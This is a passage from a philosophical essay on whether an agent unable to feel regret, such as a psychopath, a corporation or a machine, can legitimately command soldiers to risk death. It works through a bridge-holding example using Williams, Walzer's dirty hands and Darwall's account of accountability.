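# Whether an agent that cannot regret its choices can legitimately command people who can

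## What it means to command, to regret and to be unable to regret

Command authority is the standing to give orders that subordinates are bound to obey, including orders that put their lives at risk. Military officers have it, and states claim something like it over the people they conscript. The authority is legitimate when its holder has a moral right to it, not just the power to make people obey. Philosophers have long argued about where that right comes from. A narrower question is whether its holder must be capable of regret. Some agents that give orders, or might come to give them, seem unable to feel regret, guilt or grief about what follows. Psychopaths are the usual human example, and nonhuman examples include corporations, states and machines. If such an agent gives a good order that sends people to their deaths, it is not obvious that anything is missing, or that the lack would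 affect the agent's right to give the order.

Suppose an officer orders twelve soldiers to hold a bridge so that four hundred others can withdraw. The four hundred get away, and most of the twelve die. Now imagine two commanders, in otherwise identical wars, who give this order for the same reasons. They have the same rank and maps, know roughly how many soldiers will die, and correctly think the order is the best choice available. One of them can regret it and the other cannot. Did the soldiers under the commander who cannot regret it have any less of a duty to obey?

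If the twelve have a duty to obey, they have it when they hear the order. At that point nobody has died and neither commander has much to regret, so a difference in duty cannot come from what the regretting commander later feels. It would have to come from her capacity for regret, which she might never use if the enemy happened not to attack. The case also assumes that a commander able to regret would have made the same choice, which may not be true of real commanders. Someone who thinks that anticipated regret, meaning regret foreseen before a choice, makes commanders more careful could therefore still agree that the duty is the same in this case.

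### Command, advice and force

"Do this" can be an order, advice, a request for a favour or a threat. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguished orders from advice by the reason the speaker gives. Someone who commands expects obedience simply because he wills it, while someone who counsels points to a benefit for the listener. Hobbes concluded that a person can be obliged to follow a command, for instance after covenanting to obey, but not to follow advice, because anyone who ignores advice bears the harm himself. He also inferred that a commander always aims at his own benefit, which fits the bridge case badly because the people who benefit there are the four hundred.

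In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens finds the line harder to draw, because requests and advice sometimes oblige people too. A friend who asks for help moving house may leave one with no decent way to refuse. Owens distinguishes commands by how the obligation arises. The speaker communicates an intention to create the obligation by that very communication. The friend doesn't do this, and would give offence by trying. Nor does a bank robber, who gives the cashier an excellent reason to hand over the money without claiming any right to it. Strictly speaking, people obey only when they comply because of who gave the order, rather than because of a threat or the merits of what was ordered.

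In *What Is Authority?*, Hannah Arendt draws the contrast more starkly. She holds that authority excludes both persuasion, which presupposes equals trading arguments, and force: "where force is used, authority itself has failed". On this view, an officer suspends her authority if she has to argue the twelve onto the bridge, and has lost it if she drives them there at gunpoint. The claim about force seems too strong, since armies punish disobedience without thereby losing authority over soldiers, and Owens argues that a right to command often brings with it a right to enforce. But Arendt is surely right that a soldier who stays on the bridge only for fear of a court martial is responding to a threat rather than to authority.

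A soldier who obeys also gives up acting on some of his own reasons. Owens takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that a binding order gives the soldier a reason to act and also rules out acting on certain other reasons. In Owens's example, an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car. The owner's inconvenience and the public's ill feeling are real reasons against doing it, but weighing them was the officer's job, and the soldier should not weigh them again. At the bridge, on the usual understanding of military duty, the excluded reasons would include most of a soldier's interest in staying alive. American military law lets soldiers refuse patently unlawful orders, but people usually take this exception to cover war crimes, not orders that will probably get the soldier killed.

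Owens thinks Raz overlooks that when a soldier obeys a binding order, responsibility for the act passes to the officer. The owner of the car should therefore complain to the officer. The soldier may well regret having had to take the car, but he has no reason to feel guilty. The transfer does not cover atrocities, and the soldier still answers for how well he carries out the order. Some philosophers doubt that any declaration could shift blame, since blame depends on what a person knew and wanted. If Owens is right, the bridge case becomes more pressing, because twelve people let somebody else weigh their lives and also hand over responsibility for what they then do. It seems reasonable to ask what that somebody has to be like to take on this responsibility.

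None of this shows that any particular officer has the authority she claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes de facto authority, where people generally obey because many of them believe the ruler has a right to rule, from authority that includes that right. The right can be weaker or stronger. A state might merely be justified in issuing and enforcing orders, without anyone having a duty to comply. It might have the power to create duties by giving orders. Or it might have both, plus a claim to its subjects' obedience. The entry is about states, but its distinctions also apply to officers, and the bridge case is mostly about the power to create duties. Someone could think the unregretting commander was justified in giving the order, because four hundred lives depended on it, and still doubt that the twelve had a duty to follow it.

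Most theorists also accept, according to the same entry, that a legitimate order gives people a reason to act that depends on its source, not its content. If the twelve had to hold the bridge simply because holding it was the best thing to do, the two commanders could not differ, because they gave the same order. But if the duty depends on who gives the order, facts about the commander might matter, including the capacity for regret, and it takes an argument to show which ones do. The American military defines command, in the wording quoted by NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, as authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates "by virtue of rank or assignment". This definition identifies who holds legal authority, but it doesn't mention the commander's inner life and leaves the moral question open.

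### Regret and its relatives

Much of the modern discussion of regret goes back to Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* (1981). For Williams, regret in general rests on a thought like "how much better if it had been otherwise", which anyone who knows about a bad state of affairs can have. Agent-regret is narrower, because people can feel it only towards their own past actions or actions in which they see themselves as participants. Williams's example is a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. His friends will rightly try to move him towards the spectator's position, but Williams thought that people would have some doubt about a driver who got there too easily. He went further, calling it "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings towards anyone. He was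 writing about human beings, and whether his remark applies to other kinds of agents is one of the questions still to be settled.

The difference also shows in what the driver does. He may look for a way to make amends to the family, even where no amends are possible. But people sometimes pay compensation without regret, and Williams's test for this is whether the person would still feel uneasy knowing that insurance had already covered the victim's loss. If not, the person was treating the harm from outside, as a loss that somebody had to cover.

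Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* discusses a real driver, known by the pseudonym Patricia, who hit and killed a motorcyclist when the sun blinded her. Her friends kept telling her that it was just an accident, which she could not stand, and she asked why nobody understood that she had hit him. She wrote to the state's attorney asking to go to prison. Wojtowicz treats her as faultless for the sake of argument, and suggests that punishment appealed to her because being punished would at least have meant recognition that she had killed him.

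Guilt differs from agent-regret in implying fault. Other related feelings are harder to distinguish. Scarre (2017), in *The 'constitutive thought' of regret*, distinguishes them by their typical thoughts. Guilt involves acknowledging that one has done something wrong or bad, and remorse is the wish that one hadn't. Morton (2017), in *Cousins of Regret*, distinguishes them by imagined points of view. A guilty person imagines an authority who condemns the act, while a remorseful person imagines a view centred on the victim and what the act did to them. Regret needs only a well-informed point of view from which some other choice looks better. Morton doubts that these distinctions are very deep, and he finds Williams's term confusing because it seems to cover several emotions. Grief doesn't require an act of one's own, so a soldier's mother can grieve without having done anything. Scarre is tempted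 by the view that grief for a dead parent and mild regret at the same death are one feeling at different intensities, but this perhaps gives too little weight to attachment.

The regretting commander could feel any of these. She might wish that reinforcements had come in time. She might be unable to stop dwelling on having picked those twelve, which would be agent-regret, or she might simply miss them. Whether guilt would make sense is disputed, since on balance she did the right thing; the idea that she may still have wronged them is called dirty hands. An important difference from the lorry case is that the officer acted knowingly, whereas the driver had bad luck. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, separates accidents from choices like that of Agamemnon, who in Greek legend must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon his war, and who knows beforehand that either choice will be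 lamentable. The bridge order belongs with Agamemnon's choice, so conclusions about the lorry driver need further argument before they can apply to it.

One of Williams's points does carry over, namely that people can regret an act without wishing, all things considered, that they had acted otherwise. Where morality requires each of two incompatible acts, even the better one leaves regrets. A commander can therefore regret having had to give an order that she would give again. This answers the objection that she must be confused, because if the order was right there is nothing to regret. Wojtowicz separates regret further from judgments about the outcome, using the example of a rifleman in a firing squad who believes that the convict deserved to die and does not regret the death, but regrets that he was the one who did the killing. Firing squads have often loaded one rifle with a blank, which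 would be pointless if a rifleman could regret only the execution itself.

### Three ways of being unable to regret

Saying that an agent cannot regret may mean that it cannot feel distress at a past choice, that it cannot judge the choice to have been mistaken or costly, or that nothing about the choice can move it to correct its ways or repair the damage. In most people these abilities occur together, which is presumably why one word covers all three.

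A person can judge that a choice was wrong without feeling pain about it. Morton holds that an emotion needs a thought, a want and a feeling that are joined together, not merely present at the same time, and he describes a calculating psychopath who realises that he should not have done something but feels no shame about it. Scarre would not count this as regret, since he thinks regret has to hurt, at least slightly. A prime minister who "regrets" that she cannot attend a meeting is just being polite. But Scarre also notes that decision theorists sometimes use the word without reference to feeling, to mean coming to believe that an earlier decision involved an error of judgement. Williams's insurance cases show that repair can also happen without the pain.

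The decision theorists' use of "regret" gives an odd result in the bridge example, where the order was not a mistake. A commander who could regret only her own errors would find nothing to regret when she reviewed the battle, despite the deaths. Judging that an order was mistaken should therefore be kept separate from judging that it caused a loss. A commander who makes the second judgment still counts the deaths as a loss after concluding that they were worth it.

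Many disputes about commanders who cannot regret depend on which inability people have in mind. A commander who cannot correct or repair anything is dangerous on almost any view, because she will send the next twelve soldiers to hold a bridge that the last battle showed to be useless. It is much harder to say what is wrong with a commander who feels nothing but records every loss, changes the plan when it was at fault and makes sure the families are looked after. She has functional regret, a state that plays the role of regret whether or not it involves any feeling. Critics of unregretting command may be picturing the first commander and defenders the second, in which case they have not yet disagreed about any one agent.

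Being unable to regret is also different from declining to. Scarre discusses the philosopher Rüdiger Bittner, who defends leaving past deeds behind. On Bittner's view, a person can admit to having done something and add that they are no longer in it. Scarre replies by asking how we would feel if we heard this from someone who had done us a great injury. This reply has more force against a commander who could regret but has decided not to than against an agent that never had the choice.

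### Two senses of responsibility

The ambiguity of "responsible" matters just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to an agent when it comes from the agent's own values and so reveals something about the agent. An agent is accountable for an act when it is appropriate to blame them, punish them or demand redress. Because these responses can do harm, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father and is happy to be one. JoJo's cruelties are attributable to him, but Wolf argues that it may still be unfair to blame him for them, because his upbringing left him unable to see that they were wrong. Philosophers known as attributionists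 reject this excuse. They hold that if an act expresses what the agent thinks other people are worth, that is enough for blame.

The order to hold the bridge is attributable to both commanders, since each gave it for reasons she accepted. It is less clear whether both are accountable for it. Several philosophers treat blame as a move in a conversation, and on one version of this view, which the encyclopedia credits to Macnamara, successful blame leads its target to feel guilt or remorse. The unregretting commander could understand the reproach and even agree with it, but the blame would still not have succeeded in that sense. If Owens is right, obedience transfers accountability up the chain of command. If the unregretting commander cannot receive it, we would need to explain who, if anyone, is accountable instead.

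### The candidates and the four positions

Philosophers and others have proposed several different kinds of agents as ones that do not feel regret. Psychopaths can often say which acts other people condemn, but feel little of the guilt that usually accompanies that knowledge. Some people with injuries to the front of the brain no longer show regret when an option they rejected turns out to have been better. Corporations and states make decisions, and sometimes apologise and pay compensation for them, but it is doubtful that anything in them has feelings apart from their members. Many theologians have held that God is impassible, meaning beyond suffering, although Scarre points out that in Genesis God has second thoughts about having created man and sends the Flood. Machines can record a loss and revise a plan, but whether they feel anything about it is an open question.

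There are four main positions on what such an inability would mean for the twelve at the bridge. The first is that whoever orders a sacrifice must be able to feel guilt about it, because even a justified order can wrong the people who die carrying it out. The second is that a commander must be accountable, meaning someone the bereaved and the courts can blame, press for redress and punish. The third is that a commander is better without regret, which can cloud judgement and make people flinch from orders they ought to give. The fourth is that the soldiers' duty depends on the quality of the orders or on the commander's rightful title to the office, not on what the commander can feel.

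## The view that whoever orders sacrifice must be able to feel guilt

Most of the case for requiring guilt comes from writing about politicians. The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave it its usual form in *Political Action* (1973), arguing that an act of government can be exactly right in utilitarian terms, judged by its consequences for everyone's welfare, and still leave the person who did it guilty of a moral wrong. The problem is called "dirty hands" after a play by Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently, and Walzer answered that no one can.

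Walzer thought the problem of dirty hands was most acute in politics, because politicians act in other people's name, rule over them and use violence. Much the same is true of military officers. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, argues that the problem is not essentially political, since anyone may have to do something terrible to prevent something worse. So if the argument works for politicians, it should also work for the commander at the bridge, provided her order resembles theirs in the relevant respects.

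### Two leaders

Walzer's milder example is a candidate in an election that, he asks readers to assume, ought to be won. To win, the candidate must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party fixer, over school construction contracts. The candidate puts off his aides whenever they raise the subject. If the thought of the boss makes him feel unclean, Walzer finds his reluctance uninteresting: "His feelings by themselves are not important." But the candidate may also have reasons. He may suspect that his own ambition makes the deal tempting, or simply think that it is dishonest and therefore wrong. If his supporters think the election matters enough, they will hope that he makes the deal anyway. They will also prefer him to make it rather than somebody without scruples.

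In the harsher example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed. He travels to the colonial capital to negotiate and learns that bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city, set to explode within twenty-four hours. Officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are. He gives the order, even though he believes torture is always wrong and said so often during his campaign.

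In considering how the politician should feel after authorizing torture, Walzer compares him with Saint Augustine's melancholy soldier, who understood both that his war was just and that killing is terrible even in a just war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Augustine held that a warrior with a just cause and a just intention does not sin in killing his enemy, so sadness was all that anyone could ask of the soldier. But the politician has done something that he himself considers a crime, and if he said only that it was sad, he would be treating the torture as a misfortune that nobody chose.

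Walzer therefore expects the politician to acknowledge and bear his guilt, and perhaps to do penance. He calls this "the only evidence he can offer us" that the politician is both good enough for politics and not too good for it. Someone who had only scruples would have refused to give the order, while someone who was only a politician would have given it and pretended that his hands were clean.

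Walzer describes guilt as both a belief and a feeling. He says that the candidate will not merely feel bad about the deal but will "believe himself to be guilty". He also says that to feel guilty is to suffer, and that overriding a rule one believes in leaves pain behind, as it should. He seems to have assumed that the belief and the pain arrive together, as they do in most people. If a commander can have the belief without the pain, anyone who wants to disqualify her has to say which of the two a commander needs.

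### Whether a justified act can still wrong someone

Many philosophers deny that such a leader has anything to feel guilty about. Walzer was replying to two of them. R. B. Brandt held that the right guidelines and calculations would always show either that one option was right or that it did not matter which one a person chose. R. M. Hare thought that people seem to face dilemmas because the simple principles they learned as children can conflict, and that more careful moral thinking resolves the conflict. *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?* (De Wijze 2022) quotes a blunter version from Kai Nielsen, who held that anyone who chooses the lesser evil does what they "through and through" ought to do, and so does no wrong. Nielsen thought talk of dirty hands only adds confusion to an already hard choice.

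De Wijze also sets out a short proof that critics use. Suppose that the leader ought to prevent the explosions and ought not to torture anyone, but cannot do both. Suppose also that if someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do the two together. Then the leader ought to prevent the explosions without torturing anyone. But if "ought" implies "can", he can do so, which contradicts the first assumption. At least one of the assumptions must be false, and the critics reject the one that the leader faces a dilemma.

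De Wijze replies that only someone who already thinks that people can always avoid wrongdoing has reason to accept that "ought" implies "can" in such cases. He borrows a comparison with chess, where a player must always move the king out of check. Checkmate makes this impossible, but nobody concludes that the rule is incoherent. (The comparison is imperfect, as he concedes, because a checkmated player can stop playing and the leader still has to act.)

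De Wijze is more persuasive when he separates two roles a moral reason can play. A reason against torture bears on what the leader should do and also on what torture is. When the threat from the bombs outweighs that reason, it no longer settles what he should do, but the prisoner may still have a claim. The moral remainder is whatever is still owed or still wrong after a justified choice. Not every broken obligation leaves one. A parent who cancels a trip to the park to look after someone very ill can make it up to the child later with a walk and an ice cream. But de Wijze thinks a police chief who threatens a kidnapper with torture to save an abducted child has violated a requirement that no substitute could make good. He takes this distinction from Lisa Tessman, who calls requirements of this kind non-negotiable.

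Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character*, looks for the moral remainder in the complaints of the people affected. If someone breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child, it would be unreasonable to keep complaining after hearing the explanation. But if a politician has lied to people or used them for good political reasons, Williams thinks it foolish to say that they have no right to complain, even though they may understand those reasons. He would worry about a politician who sincerely thought that their complaint was just a misunderstanding. He expects remainders especially where good consequences have overridden somebody's right, since part of the point of a right is that consequences cannot simply override it. The stakes in politics can also look so large that politicians violate people's rights for a small chance of success.

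Walzer argues that nobody judges each decision only on its own circumstances, as some utilitarians might say a good person does, because people share rules and have to explain themselves to one another when they break them. He also rejects the possible reply that rules only summarize past calculations, so that someone who breaks one after careful thought could even be proud of it. People who break moral rules for good reasons are rarely proud, he says, and they tend to offer excuses alongside their justifications. An excuse typically admits a fault, whereas a justification denies one. In Walzer's example, Hamlet does both when he tells his mother that he must be cruel only to be kind, because he never denies that he is being cruel.

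Hare accepted that guilt is useful because it stops people from breaking a rule every time their calculations seem to favour doing so, and he thought a man who didn't feel it would not be such a good man. Walzer objected that a leader who accepts this explanation will probably stop feeling guilty, since he will believe that he did nothing wrong and that his guilt merely has good effects. Utilitarians would also be encouraging people they consider innocent to suffer.

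This is a good objection to Hare, but it shows only that utilitarians cannot comfortably rely on guilt, not that a wrong remains. Walzer's evidence for the wrong is how people talk and feel after breaking a rule, and Nielsen can answer that feeling guilty is different from being guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also casts doubt on inferring wrongs from people's feelings. A parent may rightly regret having to punish a child without having done anything immoral, and the entry calls remorse "at best inconclusive" as a test of dirty hands. Williams's appeal to complaints seems firmer, because the tortured prisoner has a complaint whatever the person who gave the order feels. That helps to establish that a wrong remains, but it also means the wrong would exist even if the leader could feel nothing.

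### What the guilt is for

People who accept that a wrong remains still have to explain why the leader should feel guilty about it. They usually combine three arguments: that leaders perceive the wrong through guilt, that guilt is evidence of good character, and that reluctance keeps leaders from committing needless wrongs. These arguments have different premises, and not all of them require the leader to feel anything.

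On the view that guilt is a kind of perception, justified acts can wrong people, a leader ought to recognise the wrongs she does, and guilt is how a person recognises them. If guilt is a belief, a commander who feels nothing could still have it, since she could judge that she had wronged the prisoner and set about making amends. Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, suggested that what remains after someone breaks a rule for good reasons may be a duty to make reparations, and a person can make reparations without suffering.

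The view that a commander must be able to feel guilt also requires the claim that people cannot properly grasp a wrong without emotion. De Wijze comes close to this claim. He thinks that emotions are part of moral thought and that people learn things about morality from them that theory misses. Nick (2019), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, notes that a leader's lack of emotion gives others good reason to judge that she has not fully understood the choice she faced. This seems right as an inference about ordinary people. But a colour-blind driver can tell from the position of a traffic light that it is red, and a commander who cannot feel guilt might similarly learn from the people she had wronged, or from rules, that she had wronged them. She might be at a loss in an unfamiliar case, as the driver would be with an unfamiliar set of lights.

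Some agents would fail even a requirement that they only judge, without feeling, that they had wronged someone. An agent can record twelve deaths as a loss without believing that the twelve have a complaint. An agent with functional regret might make all the repairs that regret normally prompts and still have no idea that it could owe anyone an apology. On Williams's view, that agent would be missing something whether or not it could feel pain.

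Walzer also treats guilt as evidence of what kind of leader is governing. A leader who hates ordering torture and one who doesn't mind it may give the same order and cite the same reasons, and people have an interest in knowing which of them they have. Guilt is supposed to show them, but other evidence can too. Walzer's candidate already had a history of sticking to his principles, which is why his supporters trusted him before he had anything to feel guilty about. Calling guilt the only evidence a leader can offer therefore seems too strong.

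Walzer uses the firing squad to show what a lack of guilt can reveal. He doesn't object to putting blanks in some of the rifles when the squad members believe the execution is right, since the trick spares innocent people some suffering. But suppose one of them believes the condemned man is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. If he is comforted by the thought that his rifle may have held a blank, he probably never seriously believed the man was innocent. This inference works because people who seriously hold such a belief normally feel guilty about taking part. It would not work for an agent that never feels guilt, whatever it believes.

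Some philosophers doubt that guilt is a good sign even in ordinary people. *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a dissertation on moral dilemmas, considers the idea that painful emotions show others that a person is committed to the moral ends their action failed to serve, but argues that a truly admirable person would not feel them. Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, also denies that good politicians must suffer for their dirty hands, though he expects them to acknowledge the losses.

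Williams is mainly interested in what happens before the order. He sees nothing edifying in politicians who behave as ruthlessly as their rivals and then feel miserable: "Sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians, least of all successful ones." He wants them to be reluctant, because he thinks only people who are disinclined to do disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of not doing them when they are unnecessary. He assumes that nobody is simply disposed to get it right every time. Good judgment depends on patterns of sentiment and, in a group, on which doubts people feel able to raise. People at a meeting who are all comfortable with a proposal are unlikely to ask whether there is another way.

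He also questions the common idea that leaders may order only what they would be prepared to do themselves. A politician who was quite prepared to commit violence himself might be far too willing to order it. The same worry could apply to officers, although many soldiers would presumably rather follow someone who would fight beside them.

Williams's second reason for reluctance is that it is the correct reaction even to a necessary act, because something morally bad about the act remains. This again treats guilt as a perception, and anyone who denies that there is such a remainder will reject it. The point about prevention does not depend on it. A utilitarian could want reluctant leaders simply because they do less unnecessary harm, though Williams thinks utilitarians cannot make sense of the habit they would be relying on. Prevention strictly requires only that something hold the commander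 back, which need not be a feeling. Whether reluctance actually restrains leaders is an empirical question.

### What the leader owes afterwards

Walzer compares three views of a leader who has done wrong for political ends. In the earliest, Machiavelli's, a ruler must learn "how not to be good". Walzer takes Machiavelli to mean that cruelty stays bad even when a ruler uses it well, but that success brings glory, which makes people forget the crimes. Machiavelli doesn't say what the ruler should think of himself afterwards. Walzer guesses that the ruler basks in his glory, but says readers want a record of his anguish. A commander who couldn't feel regret could therefore meet all of Machiavelli's requirements.

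A commander who cannot feel guilt could not satisfy the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber contrasted an ethic of ultimate ends, on which a Christian does right and leaves the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, on which people must answer for the foreseeable results of what they do. He thought politicians could not generally live by an ethic of ultimate ends, because politics depends on violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this an exaggeration about politics, but it is hardly one about war. On Michael Walzer's reading, Weber's politician still cares about his soul, but he surrenders it by knowingly doing bad in order to do good, and he suffers both while he is choosing and forever afterwards.

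Walzer both admires and distrusts this figure, who sends others to their deaths and tells everyone how much he suffers for it, though nobody else can check. The leader may be a hypocrite, or he may enjoy suffering. And if his own capacity for suffering is the only limit on what he does, a leader who can endure enough of it could do almost anything. Walzer thinks the limit should come from what the rest of society can bear.

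Walzer prefers the account in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about Russian terrorists who kill and then accept execution. They go to the scaffold happy, because dying completes what they set out to do and ends their guilt. Walzer finds this extreme but takes a milder lesson from it. A leader with dirty hands has committed a particular crime and should accept a particular penalty, much as people who break the law for reasons of conscience accept theirs. After that, his hands are as clean as human hands can be. Walzer admits that there is rarely anyone to impose the penalty. Still, Camus's standard requires a penalty that other people can see and limit, whereas Weber's requires private torment. A human commander who felt no guilt could still lose her rank or her liberty, so it isn't obvious that Camus's standard rules her out.

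De Wijze (2005), in *Tragic-Remorse*, identifies the dirty-handed leader's emotion as distinct from regret, agent-regret and ordinary remorse. People who feel ordinary remorse think they have been morally defective, which would be a mistake in someone who took the best course open to her. In his later paper, de Wijze describes tragic remorse as a sense of having been violated and dirtied, together with a recognition of the harm done. It fits cases in which other people's evil projects have forced the choice. Nick also defends it, arguing that it helps leaders understand what is morally required, makes them deliberate in the right way and makes their behaviour intelligible to others. These effects are useful, but it seems a conscientious person might also achieve the first two by thinking hard.

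### Orders that may wrong nobody

The commander at the bridge tortured nobody and broke no promise. She ordered soldiers to do something very dangerous, which is part of a soldier's job. If she did not wrong the twelve, she is in the position of Augustine's soldier, and nobody can ask her to feel more than sadness.

Walzer's remarks about the firing squad are even worse for defenders of the view. He says that an innocent person who has done something painful but justified should be helped to escape the sense of guilt. If that applies here, the regretting commander's friends should try to talk her out of her guilt, and the commander who cannot regret is already free of it. The second commander may lack grief or sadness, but she doesn't lack any guilt that she ought to have.

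Defenders might reply that the twelve have been wronged after all. Williams discusses a reason to think otherwise. Under what he calls Truman's kitchen-heat principle, people who go into politics should expect some rough treatment and cannot complain about it as outsiders could. Volunteers who join an army knowing the risks seem to be in a similar position. But Williams adds that some insiders get worse than they could reasonably have expected. The twelve would have a stronger complaint if they were conscripts, or if the commander had told them that relief was coming when she knew it wasn't.

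Zaibert discusses a historical case in which nobody could say that the people sacrificed had accepted the risk. The Nazis put Chaim Rumkowski in charge of the Jewish ghetto in Łódź. He deported people to places he had reason to believe were even worse, thinking he was avoiding greater evils. His counterpart in Warsaw, Adam Czerniaków, killed himself when the Nazis ordered him to help deport children. Zaibert refuses to say whose conduct was less bad. Even if someone could defend what Rumkowski did, the people he sent away surely had a complaint against him, and it is much less clear that the twelve have one against their commander.

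The deaths do not seem to count as a remainder just because nothing can replace the twelve. On Tessman's distinction their loss looks non-negotiable, but so does the loss of a firefighter who dies in a burning house, and his captain need not have wronged him by sending him in. *Political Violence* (2023) offers a subtler reason for unease, arguing that the ends people cite to justify political violence have no determinate weight, which makes uncancelled remainders likely in many cases. A commander who accepted this could seldom be sure that her side's cause had fully justified what she ordered. She would have reason for lasting doubt about whether she did wrong, which is different from guilt.

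Walzer's later work makes the bridge an even less likely example of dirty hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that only something like the death of a whole community could justify dirty hands. On that view, saving four hundred soldiers would not justify gravely wronging twelve others. So if the commander was right to give the order, it did not gravely wrong them.

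A better reply is that soldiers serve under a commander, not just under one order. The officer who has to hold a bridge today may have to abandon wounded soldiers tomorrow, or deceive her own troops to keep a plan secret. Some of these orders will wrong people even when giving them is right. If she could give them all without any sense of having wronged anyone, that seems a good reason not to appoint her. This would explain how the capacity for guilt could matter at the bridge even though she never uses it there.

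But it is an argument about whom to appoint. Williams was asking what sorts of people we want and need as politicians, and neither he nor Walzer claims that people may disobey a leader of the wrong sort. That conclusion follows only if someone unfit to give some of an office's orders has no right to give the others, which seems doubtful. If an officer is too callous to be put in charge of prisoners, her soldiers may still have to follow a good order to hold a bridge.

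Williams's point about reluctance bears more directly on the twelve, because it affects what they have reason to believe when they hear the order. Both commanders in the example are right by stipulation, but the soldiers don't know that. They probably cannot see the whole battle, so they have to trust that the bridge needs to be held and that no other way of holding it would lose fewer lives. If they know that their commander finds such orders very hard to give, they have some reason to think she looked for another way. A commander who cannot regret could give them the same assurance only if something else made her equally unwilling to waste their lives.

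## The view that whoever commands must be able to be held to account

A commander who feels no guilt might still be careful with soldiers' lives if she knew that she would have to answer for wasting them. A stronger claim is that she has no right to send anyone into danger unless she is answerable for it. Together with some common assumptions about blame and punishment, that claim yields an argument against commanders who cannot feel:

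1. An agent has legitimate authority to command only if it is accountable for its orders.
2. An agent is accountable only if it is a fit target of blame or punishment.
3. An agent is a fit target of blame or punishment only if it can suffer or feel guilt.
4. So an agent that can neither suffer nor feel guilt has no legitimate authority to command.

These premises come from separate debates, and most of the philosophers who defend them were not writing about military command. The conclusion would rule out machines that feel nothing, and it would seem to rule out corporations too, although courts fine them and people often blame them. It would not rule out psychopaths, because a psychopath who feels no guilt can still suffer in prison. Anyone who wants to exclude psychopaths has to claim that a fit target of blame must be able to feel guilt, not just suffer.

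### Who answers to whom

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains authority with the example of a man standing on a woman's foot. She could groan, and he might move because pain is bad and he is well placed to stop it, or she could demand that he move. He can treat her demand as a reason only if he accepts that she has the authority to make it, and then he must also accept that she may complain if he ignores it. Darwall calls such reasons second-personal. On his definition, person A has practical authority over person B if and only if B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for complying. He gives the military chain of command as an example.

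This makes the accountability of people who receive orders part of the meaning of authority. When a sergeant orders a private to do push-ups, the private answers to the sergeant, but nothing in this view makes the sergeant answer to the private. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall uses the same connection to argue, against Joseph Raz, that a person does not acquire authority over others just because following her would help them act on the reasons they already have. Hobbes held that subjects can never justly punish their sovereign, and believers who think that God may command them do not usually think that God answers to anyone.

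Darwall has an argument that could make commanders answerable too. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, the book in which he developed his account, he thinks that anyone who makes a demand must assume the recipient can recognise the authority behind it and act on it freely, rather than out of fear. Darwall infers that when the sergeant gives the private an order, the private must be able to make the same demand of himself, from a point of view that they share. They are therefore equals in one respect, whatever their ranks, because each can make claims on the other as a free and rational person. If this is right, the private can demand that the sergeant not waste the private's life.

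The reviewer doubts that everyone has to accept this, and asks what mistake someone would make by opting out of making demands altogether, like Rousseau's solitary walker. A machine might be in that position. If it gave instructions only because soldiers tend to follow them, it would presuppose nothing about their standing, but on Darwall's account it would not be exercising authority either. Its instructions would be more like the groan, which can give people a reason to do something without demanding it of them.

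A simpler argument for the first premise starts from what commanders owe their soldiers. Darwall thinks nobody can have a moral obligation without being responsible to someone for meeting it. He imagines a man who takes great care not to step on people's feet, and thinks he has the weightiest of reasons not to, but denies that anyone may demand this of him. The man respects the rule without respecting the people it protects. A commander who never wasted a life, but thought her soldiers would have no standing to complain if she did, would treat them in much the same way. Soldiers might well prefer her to a careless officer who listened to complaints. Still, if she has an obligation not to waste their lives, it seems that somebody must be entitled to hold her to it.

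This supports a fairly modest form of accountability. Suppose the commander at the bridge stays with the twelve and dies there. Nobody can question or punish her afterwards, but her order was still binding, so authority cannot require that a commander actually be held to account. Her order was also right, so there may be nothing to blame her for. The twelve can still require that she would have been a fit target of blame if she had wasted their lives. They and their families might also expect her to explain the order, and a commander without feelings could do that as well as anyone.

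### Blame and deserved guilt

P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) strongly influenced modern discussion of blame. Strawson wanted to reconcile philosophers who think people can be responsible in a deterministic world with those who think they cannot. He drew attention to "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, indignation and guilt, which people feel in response to the good or ill will they see in one another or in themselves. People tend to suspend these attitudes towards small children or the severely deranged, and think instead about how to manage or treat them. On this approach, to call a commander accountable is to say that resentment and indignation towards her would be appropriate.

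People's actual feelings cannot settle that. *Who is responsible?* (2025) reports an objection from Manne that reactive attitudes often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups in line, instead of tracking moral judgments. This is an obvious worry in armies, where it may be easier to be angry with a private than with a general. People also readily blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment with stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story included a moral violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not think worse of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. This is evidence that people can blame a machine, but it does not show that the machine deserves blame.

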